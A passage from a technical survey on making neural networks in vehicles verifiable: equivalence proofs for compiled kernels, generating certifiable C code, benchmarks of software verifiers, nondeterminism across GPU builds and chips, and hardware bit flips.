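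Bolt merges the two programs into one that runs the matching loops together, so that Z3 only has to reason about one pass at a time. The merged program has 28 + 11 − 10 = 29 loops. Bolt cuts it at the loops into 15 pieces, which Z3 checks separately. When Gaonkar and colleagues gave another solver the smallest merged program without any relations, it found no proof in a day, whereas Bolt took one second.

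#### Fixed sizes

Bolt's proofs hold only for particular dimensions. Address calculations multiply dimensions together, and solvers handle products of unknowns badly, so Bolt replaces the dimensions with fixed numbers before it calls Z3. Each run had a six-hour limit.

| Layer | Loops in the merged program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, three kinds | 4 | proved at the real hardware size in 313 to 391 seconds |
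| Linear layer | 29 | proved with a 32 × 32 weight matrix in 5.1 hours, timed out at the real hardware size |
| Convolution | 12 | proved at a small size in 413 seconds, timed out at a larger one |
| Convolution that adds to earlier results | 12 | proved at the real hardware size in 5.7 hours |

The small proofs still check the loop structure and the layout. They don't rule out an error that appears only at full size, such as a buffer overflow, so the linear layer that a FlexASR user would run remains unproved. The convolution proved at full size uses a hardware option that the compiler under study does not use. Gaonkar and colleagues added it.

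#### What the user does

Besides the 29 rewriting steps, the linear layer needed 11 statements about the layout, 31 loop conditions derived from those statements, and 25 further conditions that the user wrote by hand. Z3 checks every condition, so a wrong one makes the proof fail, but a wrong rewriting rule can make the proof succeed when the code is not equivalent to the network. The hardware model also has to match the chip. Gaonkar and colleagues know of public models for only three neural accelerators, all from the same compiler project, so a maker of vehicle chips would have to supply its own.

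### What counts as equal

The value of these proofs for safety depends on how each tool treats arithmetic.

| Tool | Arithmetic | Sizes | Still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon, with TensorRight's method | real numbers; functions such as the exponential left almost undefined | any | the instruction descriptions and Amazon's compiler |
| Volta | real numbers; conversions between floating-point formats ignored | fixed | the translation from PTX to machine code |
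| Bolt | hardware operations left undefined; user rules relate them to real numbers | fixed | the user's rules and the hardware model |

A checker that reasons over real numbers is designed to accept any reordering of a sum. According to Driscoll and colleagues, optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, so a checker that required an exact match would reject most of them. But programs that are equal over the real numbers can give very different results in float32, as the two softmax kernels show. If both scores are 100, the direct kernel has to compute e^100, which is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ and too large for float32. It divides infinity by infinity and returns an undefined result, while the faster kernel returns 0.5. The faster kernel is better in this case, but Volta would also accept replacing it with the direct one.

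Volta also assumes that converting a value between floating-point formats leaves it unchanged. A kernel that keeps its running total in float16 computes 2,048 + 1 as 2,048, yet Volta would accept it as equivalent to a float32 kernel. Volta therefore cannot detect a bug that converts a value to float16 by mistake, like the one in torch.compile.

Leaving an operation undefined, by contrast, lets the solver assume only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The checker therefore treats (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) as different expressions and rejects the reordering. If it does find two programs equal, their outputs agree bit for bit, however the operation rounds.

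Bolt combines both approaches. FlexASR uses several fixed-point formats and its own AdaptivFloat format, and Bolt leaves the operations on these formats undefined. So that the original program can be compared with the compiled one, the user adds a rule that replaces a real multiplication with converting both factors to AdaptivFloat, multiplying them there, and converting the result back. This rule is mathematically false because the conversion rounds. The other rules let the user regroup sums before this replacement. The complete proof therefore ignores rounding when it equates the real-valued layer with the hardware.

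The last part of the proof is stronger because it assumes nothing about how AdaptivFloat operations round. The rewritten program applies the same operations as the hardware model, and Z3 proves that their results are equal. Someone who wants a guarantee for the chip should therefore verify the rewritten program, or bound its error, instead of the original. Either would require AdaptivFloat's rounding rules, which Bolt's proof does not use.

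### Carrying a property through an approximate equivalence

If two programs are equal only in real arithmetic, a property can still carry over, but it needs a margin. Let N be the idealized network and C the compiled program. The argument has two steps:

1. The equivalence proof shows that C in real arithmetic equals N, so C in real arithmetic has the margin that the verifier proved for N.
2. A deviation bound d limits how far C on the chip can stray from C in real arithmetic, which leaves a margin of at least the original minus 2d.

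The rounding-error bound has to describe the compiled program. Suppose the idealized margin is 0.5, and the rounding error of each score is at most 0.1 in the original order of operations and 0.3 in the compiled order. Using 0.1 would leave a margin of 0.3 and suggest that the class is safe. The correct calculation is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, which does not show that the class is safe. The equivalence proof does not reveal this mistake, because it holds for both orders.

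A verifier may instead have proved the property for the uncompiled floating-point program. The argument must then relate that program to real arithmetic, and real arithmetic to the compiled program, so both errors reduce the margin. With the same figures, a margin of 0.5 falls to 0.5 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.3) = −0.3. Verifying the idealized network is the better starting point here, although the uncompiled program is closer to what runs.

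Driscoll and colleagues doubt that such bounds are useful for GPU kernels, because the worst-case error of a reordered tensor computation is huge for contrived inputs. Murray's order-independent bound is more encouraging because it would still hold after many of the rewrites these tools accept, but his results come from small dense networks.

### Integer code

Integer networks avoid much of this difficulty. A neuron's sum uses only integer addition and multiplication. If two such formulas are equal for all real numbers, they are equal for all integers, and they stay equal if a 32-bit register wraps around, because wrapping only discards multiples of 2³². A proof over real numbers is therefore exact for this part of an INT8 kernel, however the compiler divides the sum among the chip's units.

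Clipping partial sums breaks the argument, as in the ONNX Runtime case, and so does rounding in the middle of a sum. If a compiler splits a neuron's sum of 100 into two halves of 50 and divides each by 128 before adding them, both halves round to 0. Dividing the whole sum gives 0.78, which rounds to 1, so a checker that ignored rounding would wrongly accept the split.

A checker could handle requantization by treating it as an unspecified function. It would use integer algebra to prove that the network and the compiled code compute equal sums, and applying the same requantization to equal sums gives equal outputs. This can prove bit-exact equivalence even though the rounding rule has not been disclosed. The verifier that proves the original property still needs that rule, or an encoding broad enough to cover it.

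Some valid optimizations would fail this check. For example, a compiler may take the largest of several sums before requantizing instead of afterwards. This saves work and is correct because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. A solver with no information about requantization can't confirm this, so its user would have to add the fact as a rule and prove that it holds for the chip's arithmetic.

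None of the tools described here has a reported proof for an INT8 network. Volta does not support rounding to an integer or bit shifts on tensor values, so it would need an extension before it could compare quantized kernels.

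## Can the network be turned into C code that existing tools can check?

A small network can run as ordinary C code on a processor core, which avoids the accelerator and its undocumented kernels. Makers of brake controllers and flight software have checked C programs for decades and already have compilers, timing analyzers and code verifiers to do it. How well these tools work on a neural network depends mostly on its size.

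### One block of C per layer

ACETONE is a code generator for aircraft software. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022), in *ACETONE*, introduced it for feed-forward networks, in which data flows only from input to output. The generator reads the network from an ONNX file or a similar description and orders the layers so that each one follows the layers that feed it. It then fills in a C template for each layer. Results go into arrays whose sizes are fixed at compile time, so the program never requests memory while it runs. In outline, a fully connected layer with three inputs and two outputs looks like this:

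```
for (i = 0; i < 2; ++i) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 3; ++j)
        sum += weight[i][j] * in[j];
    out[i] = sum;
}
```

The C code performs the same additions in the same order on every run, and that order is visible in the source. A verifier's designer can therefore copy the order instead of guessing it. The backdoor of Zombori and colleagues worked because the solver added a bias at a different point from the network.

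Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, argue that the generated code preserves the network's meaning because it carries out the operations in the network's description and its outputs on test data match the training framework's to within numerical error. Reviewers can check the operations by tracing each layer to its block of C. The match in outputs is shown only by tests, so it is weaker evidence than the equivalence proofs in the previous section.

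De Albuquerque Silva's *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* gives early results on how closely the outputs match, listing the largest error for each of six networks. The error was zero for three, including one in integer arithmetic. A float32 network with sigmoid neurons was off by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the gap between neighboring float32 numbers just below 1. The largest error, 0.0046, came from a network for aircraft collision avoidance. It equals 19/4096 to the digits given, which suggests that the network's scores are float32 values in the thousands, where an error of that size is relatively small. The error could still change the advisory if two scores nearly tie.

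### A compiler that keeps the arithmetic

The C compiler can still undo this work if its options let it regroup a sum or fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Most developers of safety-related software therefore switch off risky optimizations and use a compiler with evidence of its correctness.

CompCert provides the strongest evidence that compiled code matches its C source. Its developers proved in Rocq that if it compiles a program, the assembly code behaves as the C source specifies. The proof covers floating-point operations, so the compiler preserves the order and rounding of additions. It does not cover the C mathematics library or handwritten inline assembly. It also applies only to programs without undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. The absence of undefined behavior is easier to check in generated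 network code than in most C programs, because the loop limits and array sizes are constants and the weights do not affect which addresses the code reads.

CompCert generates code for Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V processors, among others. A carmaker using a controller that CompCert does not support needs a conventional compiler and an argument for trusting it.

This combination suits Murray's float32 certificates. The loop above adds and rounds as his machine-checked proofs assume, and CompCert would preserve that behavior in the machine code. The processor must also be set to keep extremely small results instead of replacing them with zero. Nobody has reported building the whole chain, but each part exists for small dense networks.

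### Bounding the running time

A controller that decides 20 times a second has at most 50 milliseconds for each decision. Its developers need the worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take for any input. Test runs can't establish this time, because a later run may be slower. When Aït-Aïssa and colleagues timed one layer ten times, nine runs took about 500,000 cycles and the tenth took far longer.

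Static timing analysis works on the compiled program instead. A tool such as OTAWA, which the ACETONE team uses, calculates the maximum number of cycles each stretch of instructions can take on a given processor and multiplies it by the number of times the stretch can run. The multiplication is easy for network code because every loop count is known in advance. Modeling the processor is harder, since caches and pipelines make the time an instruction takes depend on what ran before.

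The ACETONE team takes its measurements on a Texas Instruments processor with four Arm Cortex-A15 cores. OTAWA has no model of that chip, so the team computed its bounds for the LPC2138, a small Arm microcontroller. For a network modeled on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches, the bound was 29 billion cycles on one core, or 29 seconds at 1 GHz.

Spreading the layers over four cores lowered the bound by only 8%, to 26.8 billion. The first two convolutions account for 83% of the total, and the generator could not split them across cores because it treats each layer as a single task. The bound for the branched part alone fell by 46%. On the Texas Instruments chip, the measured gain for the whole network was also 8%, but the branched part gained only 31% because cores sometimes had to wait before passing on their results.

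Cores that share memory slow one another down. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues added a margin to every bound to cover this effect in the four-core figures, instead of analyzing it. They measured heavy interference while all four cores loaded the input. A multi-core bound is therefore reliable only if the margin is large enough to cover the interference.

### The price in speed

Plain loops use a modern processor inefficiently. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) found that rewriting each convolution as a matrix multiplication halved the measured time on average. Another version, which uses vector instructions and splits the matrices into blocks that fit the processor's caches, cut the time by 98%. If that 98% is relative to the original loops, they take about 50 times as long as this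 version.

The fast version is harder to certify. Vector code usually keeps several partial sums at once, so the documentation has to include them when it gives the order of additions. CompCert does not vectorize loops on its own, and its proof does not cover vector instructions inserted as assembly code. The team still kept the timing predictable by using formulas to set the block sizes, which reduced cache misses by up to 60%.

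Generated C can be faster than a general-purpose runtime. *A Compositional Approach Using Keras for Neural Networks in Real-Time Systems* reports that its generated C had a measured worst-case time 62% lower on average than TensorFlow Lite's on the paper's own benchmarks. A runtime does extra work for every layer, such as looking up which routine to call, and in a small network this can take longer than the arithmetic. Optimized kernels matter more as the layers grow.

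### Which networks fit on which controllers

Any automotive processor with a C compiler can run such code if it has enough memory and time. That includes the microcontrollers that run braking and steering functions, and the Arm cores beside the accelerator in a chip such as the TDA4. Tool makers have begun to sell carmakers software that converts networks to C. dSPACE's *Neural Net Coder* generates C that developers can place as a block in TargetLink, the company's code generator for control software. It also estimates running time and memory use early in a project.

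Memory is the first limit. A float32 weight takes four bytes, so the cruise control network of Teuber and colleagues, with over 12,000 parameters, needs about 50 kilobytes. The 3.96-million-parameter classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyzed would need 16 megabytes, as much as the largest vehicle microcontrollers can store. AlexNet, an older image classifier that the ACETONE team uses as a test case, has about 60 million weights and needs 240 megabytes.

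Time is usually the tighter limit for camera networks. An image classifier with a billion multiplications takes a second per image on a 1 GHz core that completes one multiplication per cycle, but a camera delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. One of the early collision avoidance networks had a worst-case bound of 29 million cycles, or about 0.1 seconds at 300 MHz, a common speed for chassis controllers. The bound would differ on another chip, but it suggests that networks of this size are realistic, unlike lane detection from camera images.

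### Model checking the code

Once the network is in C, a developer can also give it to a software verifier, which tries to prove that an assertion in a program holds for every possible input. Many of these tools are bounded model checkers, which unroll the program's loops, translate the program into a logical formula over the bits of its variables, and pass the formula to a solver such as those in the section on integer networks. The formula describes the arithmetic the code performs, so a correct proof needs no separate allowance for rounding.

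Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, took this approach with the model checker ESBMC, for both floating-point and fixed-point code. They illustrate the need for it with the function

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

which must not fall below 2.7. At x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498 it equals 2.745 in real arithmetic. With 6 fractional bits, dropping the remainder turns the inputs into 47/64 and 31/64, and the result is 2.6875, which violates the property. (The paper prints 2.6867, which is not a multiple of 1/64.) Rounding the inputs to the nearest value instead gives 0.75 and 0.5, and the result is 2.75, which satisfies it. The code has to state the rounding rule, so a verifier that works on the code can't overlook it.

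Before calling the solver, Sena and colleagues used interval analysis to narrow the range of every variable and replaced functions such as the sigmoid with lookup tables. They verified or found counterexamples for 52 test cases, and reported that networks with hundreds of neurons took less than an hour to check.

### Eight verifiers on 912 problems

Some of the same researchers later asked whether software verifiers could handle such code without this special preparation. Their first benchmark, *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), contained 607 properties with known answers. It used C code generated by onnx2c and keras2c, because automated verifiers can't analyze the mix of several languages and an interpreter in PyTorch and TensorFlow.

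Manino and colleagues expanded NeuroCodeBench to 912 problems in version 2.0, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property holds in 450 problems and fails in 462. For single functions, they found the answer by testing every float32 input, which is feasible because there are only about 4.3 billion.

One problem concerns SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), whose float32 version can fall as x grows, as the first section showed. The C program lets the verifier choose any two float32 numbers x₁ ≤ x₂ and asserts that SoftSign(x₂) is at least SoftSign(x₁). The assertion fails for x₁ = 15 and x₂ = 15.00000286 because the exact second denominator, 16.00000286, lies halfway between two float32 numbers and rounds up to 16.00000381. The denominator therefore grows by a larger fraction than the numerator, and the quotient drops.

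The researchers ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 software verification competition, SV-COMP, and allowed 15 minutes per problem. In the table, a false proof means that a verifier reported that a property holds when it does not, and a false alarm means that it reported a violation when the property holds.

| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct violations | False proofs | False alarms | No verdict |
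|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms, which waste engineers' time but do not cause an unsafe network to be accepted. Only PeSCo produced false proofs, all ten on networks that encode logic puzzles. Manino and colleagues caution that some answers may have been correct by chance, since about half the properties hold.

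The benchmark also gives limited evidence of how often converting a network to C changes the verdict on a property. Some of its problems came from VNN-COMP, where verifiers had found counterexamples to 208 properties. For two of these properties, none of the counterexamples violated the property in the C version. The researchers could not check the opposite case, in which a property proved for the idealized network fails in C.

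### Why the verifiers fail

Size is the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about a single small layer, with 2 to 10 values, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. None of the eight verifiers returned a verdict on the probability density networks from VNN-COMP, which have layers of 32 to 64 neurons. A layer of 64 neurons with 64 inputs needs 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, and a bit-precise formula has to describe the rounding of each one. ESBMC solved none of the logic puzzle networks with more than about 700 parameters. Manino and colleagues believe it ran out of time on the larger ones while unrolling the program, before it reached the solver.

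Verifiers for idealized networks do better because they can bound a whole layer at once, whereas a general software verifier treats the same layer as nested loops over arrays. The lack of such bounds probably also explains much of the difference from the results of Sena and colleagues, who narrowed the variables' ranges before calling the solver. Their test cases also differed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

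The C mathematics library raises a separate issue. The C standard leaves the exact rounding of functions such as the exponential and the hyperbolic tangent to each implementation, and 180 of the problems call such functions. Manino and colleagues gave the verifiers the source code of two mathematics libraries. With one of them, MUSL, false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka almost disappeared on these problems. CPAChecker and PeSCo returned more verdicts, but most were wrong, and ESBMC solved fewer problems because it had more code to analyze. A developer can avoid the issue by using ReLU, or by replacing each function with a table as Sena and colleagues did.

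### Progress since 2018

Manino and colleagues describe the tools' progress as non-monotonic but constant. The clearest improvement is in correctness. After the first benchmark entered SV-COMP in 2024, several developers fixed their verifiers, and ESBMC's wrong answers on version 2.0 fell from 295 to zero. Most came from a previously unnoticed bug in its implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops.

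The number of solved problems shows no such steady rise. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162, the 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers. The 2026 version is as reliable as the 2024 one on this benchmark but solves fewer problems, so these figures give no reason to expect that software verifiers will soon handle even a cruise control network with 256 neurons. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they ran it unmodified for this comparison.

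## Does the accelerator give the same answer every time?

Generated C code adds the same numbers in the same order on every run. An accelerator does not always do so, because it divides the work among many units and the tool that builds its program chooses among several kernels for each layer. The result for one camera frame, and the time it takes, can therefore differ between two runs of the same program, two builds of the same network, or two chips. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, call inference deterministic if one platform always gives the same output for the same model and input, and consistent if all platforms give that output.

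### Two runs of the same program

GPU programs often sum a long list of numbers with atomic additions, where each thread adds its number to a shared total as soon as the number is ready. The hardware ensures that no addition gets lost, but it does not fix their order, so the rounding can differ from run to run.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured whether summation order can change a classifier's decision in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. Their simplest classifier checks whether a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs reaches a threshold. For points exactly on the threshold, changing the order moved the float64 result by up to 3 × 10⁻⁹, but in 1,000 real runs on an NVIDIA H100 it moved by only 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. They then shifted the classifier away from the threshold in steps of 10⁻¹². The real runs stopped changing class after 700 steps,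 but some orders still changed it until step 2,400. Repeating a test 1,000 times therefore covered less than a third of the range in which the order can change the class.

Other workloads running on the same GPU also affect the order. The researchers ran matrix multiplications in the background and searched for a matrix size that pushed the classifier toward a chosen class. For points close enough to the threshold, this worked in at least 82.7% of runs. Dividing the GPU among several users also changed the order, while limiting its power had little effect.

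They repeated the experiment on a network that sorts scientific papers by topic from their citations. A paper counted as wrong if any of 10,000 runs misclassified it. On average over 100 trained copies, the network classified 405 of 500 papers correctly, both with and without PyTorch's deterministic kernels. Background work chosen to cause errors lowered this to 403. When the researchers altered the inputs to bring them close to a change of class, the count was 316 with deterministic kernels and 303 with the background work. A search for the worst order lowered it to 298, but it allowed orders the GPU may never use. Ordinary variation between runs did almost no harm here, but a robustness test that uses a single order can be too optimistic for inputs near a decision boundary.

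How much of this applies to a camera network depends on its operators. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, ran the PyTorch functions documented as nondeterministic 10,000 times each and found variation in only nine. Those nine include transposed convolution, whose outputs varied by a few parts in a million on average, but not ordinary convolution. Networks that label every pixel, as a lane network does, often use transposed convolution to restore the image's resolution.

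TensorRT fixes the kernels when it builds the engine. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is TensorRT inference deterministic/reproducibile?*, the same engine should give the same output for the same input. That is weaker evidence than a specification, and it does not cover custom kernels. In another thread on the forum, *TensorRT Custom Plugin Produces Non-Deterministic Results with Identical Inputs Across 20 Iterations*, the suggested causes of the varying results include atomic additions and a plug-in that starts work on a different queue from the one TensorRT gave it. With the wrong queue, one kernel may read a value before another has finished writing it.

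### Two builds of the same network

TensorRT's builder times the available kernels for each layer and keeps the combination that makes the engine fastest. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, system noise can change which kernel the builder picks when timings are similar. Different kernels add in different orders or use different algorithms, so separate builds typically do not return bit-identical results.

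Shafi, Pandit and colleagues, in *Repercussions of Using DNN Compilers on Edge GPUs*, tested networks on two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Xavier NX and AGX. They built each network three times in 16-bit floating point and counted the ImageNet photographs that two builds labelled differently.

| Board and network | Builds 1 and 2 | Builds 2 and 3 | Builds 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NX, ResNet-18 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
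| AGX, ResNet-18 | 243 | 224 | 183 |
| AGX, VGG-16 | 269 | 0 | 269 |
| AGX, Inception v3 | 461 | 296 | 497 |

These mismatches made up 0.1% to 0.8% of all predictions. Even in float32, the builds disagreed on up to 347 images. For one ResNet-18 layer, the kernel chosen in the second build was only 0.2% faster than its rival, and it had been 11% slower in the first build. The label changed only where two classes nearly tied. In the ResNet-18 run that was examined, the probabilities differed by 0.001 to 0.007, and the label from one build was always among the other's top five.

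Three builds with each of two TVM tuning tools, AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, gave identical labels. Shafi and colleagues attribute this to a check that rejects a kernel if its output differs from the unoptimized one by more than about one part in a thousand. Even with this check, labels can differ between builds when two scores nearly tie. Builds that agree with one another may also still differ from the original network. The TVM builds were 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the uncompiled networks. TensorRT's builds disagreed with one another but kept the original accuracy almost exactly.

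TensorFlow makes a similar choice just before the first inference of each session, so restarting the program can have the same effect as a new build. It times each convolution algorithm once, on random data, and other traffic on the memory bus can change which one runs fastest. In 33 sessions on one NVIDIA P100, Schlögl and colleagues recorded six different sequences of algorithms, which produced four different outputs. Of 99 GPU outputs, 39 were not deterministic. The researchers traced this to the choice of algorithm and ruled out races between threads.

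The choice of kernels also depends on the size of the input, so processing four camera images as one batch can use different kernels from processing them one at a time. A new library version can change the choice too, because it may add, remove or speed up kernels. Builds can also differ on Drive platforms. In *Deterministic TensorRT optimization*, domagoj.krivosic built one model twice in a row on a DRIVE AGX with an old version, TensorRT 5.1.2, and got files of different sizes.

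### Two different chips

Schlögl and colleagues ran three image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 of which had only CPUs. For the same model and input, the platforms returned up to 26 different outputs. Each GPU produced a unique output, so the output alone identified the GPU.

On CPUs, the differences came mainly from the width of the vector instructions, which determines how many partial sums a processor keeps. The number of cores also mattered, because each core's share of the work can become too small for the widest instructions. Nine processor designs gave five different outputs with 2 cores and three with 16. On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 gave identical results for the first 16 convolutions of a network, but for the last three, one used the Winograd method and the other used matrix multiplication. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*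 (2026) also attributes differences between GPUs to the size of the blocks into which a kernel divides its data and the order in which the hardware schedules groups of threads.

Such differences rarely change the label of a natural image. In an example from a presentation by Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors label an input "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, and an AMD processor labels it "Coat" with 0.49999996. Their earlier work showed that a search can find such inputs.

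A carmaker that uses two generations of NVIDIA chips can't avoid the problem by shipping one engine. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*, an engine normally runs only on the type of device it was built on, and DRIVE OS does not support the option that lifts this restriction.

### Time to an answer

Kernel choice affects speed as well as rounding. On the AGX, ResNet-18 took 3.93 milliseconds per image in one TensorRT build, 5.34 in another and 6.21 in a third. The time also varied within a single build, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the average.

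Shafi and colleagues recommend the TVM tools for real-time use, partly because TVM's engines were many times faster, but some of the reported times are not credible. They report 0.228 milliseconds for VGG-16, which needs about 15 billion multiplications per image. The board's 64 tensor cores can do at most about 4.7 trillion a second in 16-bit floating point, so ordinary convolution would take more than 3 milliseconds, and the Winograd method would not save enough time to explain the difference. The measurement probably left out part of the work, such as waiting for the GPU to finish.

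Running several networks at once adds delays that single-network tests cannot show. When Shafi and colleagues went from 1 to 16 networks, the time to load an image more than doubled because the networks competed for the memory bus. Inference also slowed down, most of all with TensorRT. One reason, according to NVIDIA's *Optimizing TensorRT Performance*, is that concurrent streams leave a network fewer computing resources than it had when the builder chose its kernels, so those kernels may no longer be the best. Shafi and colleagues call their analysis worst-case, but it gives no upper bound because it rests on measured times.

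In a control loop, a late answer can have the same effect as a wrong one. If the lane network misses its deadline, the steering software has to reuse the previous frame's result or run without one.

### Settings that fix the result

The remedy depends on the cause, and so does the price.

| Cause | Setting | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions in a long sum | add partial sums in a fixed order | up to 7.8% more time, depending on the GPU |
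| PyTorch's index_add | deterministic kernel | 161 µs instead of 12.8 µs |
| A small graph network in PyTorch | deterministic kernels | 3.92 ms instead of 2.17 ms |
| TensorFlow's choice of convolution | determinism flag | no figure |
| TensorRT's choice of kernel | editable timing cache | none against the build it copies |

The first three rows come from *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. On an AMD chip, one of the fixed-order sums was the fastest method. A framework's deterministic kernel can be slow, as with index_add, and PyTorch reported an error when the researchers asked for a deterministic result from scatter_reduce. In the same paper, the graph network ran about 30 times faster on an accelerator from Groq, which plans every cycle in advance and so fixes both the result and the run time. Some of the researchers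 worked for Groq or its subsidiary.

With its determinism flag set, TensorFlow uses the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, so two GPUs that support different algorithms can still give different results.

For TensorRT, the developer sets the kEDITABLE_TIMING_CACHE flag at the first build and keeps the log and the cache file, which record the kernel chosen for each layer. A later build can read the cache file and choose the same kernels. Shafi and colleagues tested an earlier form of this technique. All label mismatches disappeared in the four cases above, and the ResNet-18 builds ran in 3.93, 3.93 and 3.94 milliseconds. They compared only labels, so the test doesn't show that the outputs were bit-identical.

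Archiving the engine file is simpler still, since a car that keeps running the same engine needs no second build. The cache is useful when a developer has to rebuild, for example after an upgrade that makes the safety runtime reject old engines. It can't help if the new version no longer contains a kernel recorded in the cache.

### What integer arithmetic fixes

Integer addition that wraps around gives the same sum in any order (see the section on compiled code), and that sum is correct as long as it fits in the integer type, even if an intermediate step overflows. For example, in signed 8-bit arithmetic, the first step of 100 + 100 − 100 gives 200, which wraps to −56. Subtracting 100 gives −156, which wraps to 100, the correct answer.

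The result of saturating addition can depend on the order of operations, as in the ONNX Runtime case. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, computing 100 + 100 − 100 from left to right gives 27, because 100 + 100 clips to 127. Doing the subtraction first gives 100. Results could differ in this way when a network adds the 8-bit outputs of three branches and the compiler can choose which two to add first.

A developer can rule out clipping inside a neuron by checking its weights. With 8-bit inputs and zero points of 0, no input is larger than 128 in size, so no partial sum can exceed 128 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the neuron from the first section, with weights 127 and −76, that limit is 128 × 203 = 25,984, which fits into 16 bits, so the additions can run in any order without clipping. In general, a 16-bit total is safe if the absolute values add up to no more than 255, and a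 32-bit total is safe if they add up to less than about 16.7 million.

Integer arithmetic also reduces the effect of which kernel the builder picks, because two kernels that exactly compute the same sum give the same total and can differ only in rescaling. Different chips still round differently, as the comparison of integer rules showed. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021), a blog post, describes unexpected results of this kind from quantized networks on phones.

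Few studies have measured how much integer arithmetic reduces deviations. Schlögl and colleagues write that fixed-point arithmetic "reportedly" removes all of them, citing their own earlier work. Shafi and colleagues timed INT8 engines but reported label mismatches only for FP16 and FP32. Integer arithmetic also doesn't help with layers left in floating point or with variation in timing.

### Why a carmaker needs the same answer twice

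Repeatable results matter most immediately for testing. If a network fails on a recorded scene and passes after a change, an engineer wants to know whether the change caused the difference. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, the engineer has to repeat the test about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Accident investigators have a similar need. To replay a decision exactly, they need the camera bytes the chip received, the engine file, the library and driver versions, the same type of chip, and any values the software carried over from earlier frames. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* describes exact replay of a car's decisions as important for audits and says that tracking driver versions takes considerable engineering effort.

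Reproducibility also makes redundant computation easier to check. Some systems run the same computation on two channels and treat a disagreement as a sign of a hardware fault. If the channels are bit-exact, any difference can trigger an alarm. Otherwise, the comparison needs a tolerance, which also hides small faults. Two separately built TensorRT engines that disagree on 0.1% to 0.8% of images would raise a false alarm every 4 to 33 seconds at 30 frames a second. Driving networks usually have far fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000, so the real rate would probably be lower. Loading the same engine file on two chips of the same type removes this cause of disagreement.

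For a verifier, a deterministic chip computes one function, while a nondeterministic one requires a proof for a whole set of possible outputs.

These are engineering reasons, and ISO 26262 requires less. It requires configuration management, so a carmaker must be able to identify and recreate what went into a release. Archiving the engine, the timing cache and the toolchain helps with this. Where software parts with different safety ratings share a chip, the standard also requires evidence that they do not interfere with one another, for example by delaying one another's execution. Limits on memory traffic help here. Neither requirement means that two runs must return the same bits, but developers adopt bit-exact replay because it makes the required testing and analysis easier.

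## What can be proved about bit flips in the hardware?

Every proof so far assumes that the chip holds the right weights and calculates correctly. A particle of radiation, a worn transistor or an attacker can flip a stored bit, and the network then computes a function that nobody verified. Tools can now prove that changing any one weight or bias would not alter a result, but only for small networks and limited sets of inputs.

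### Where bits flip

*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists the natural causes of bit flips at ground level: neutrons from cosmic rays, which strike the silicon, and alpha particles, which come from traces of radioactive material in the chip. A flip caused by one such particle is called a single-event upset. Smaller transistors and lower voltages make upsets more likely. Attackers can also flip bits in DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, by repeatedly reading neighboring rows, a technique called Rowhammer.

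The damage depends on what the bit was for:

- Weight memory. The wrong weight stays until the program reloads it, so it affects every frame. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) gives this reuse as a reason to protect weights first.
- Activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. A flip usually affects one frame.
- Accumulators, the registers that hold a neuron's running sum. An upset spoils one output, but a permanent defect spoils the output of every neuron that uses the register.
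- Control logic, such as address counters. A flip can make a whole layer read the wrong data, or stop the program.

Permanent defects often leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes such faults as common in memristive chips, which store weights as electrical resistances.

### Why the number format matters

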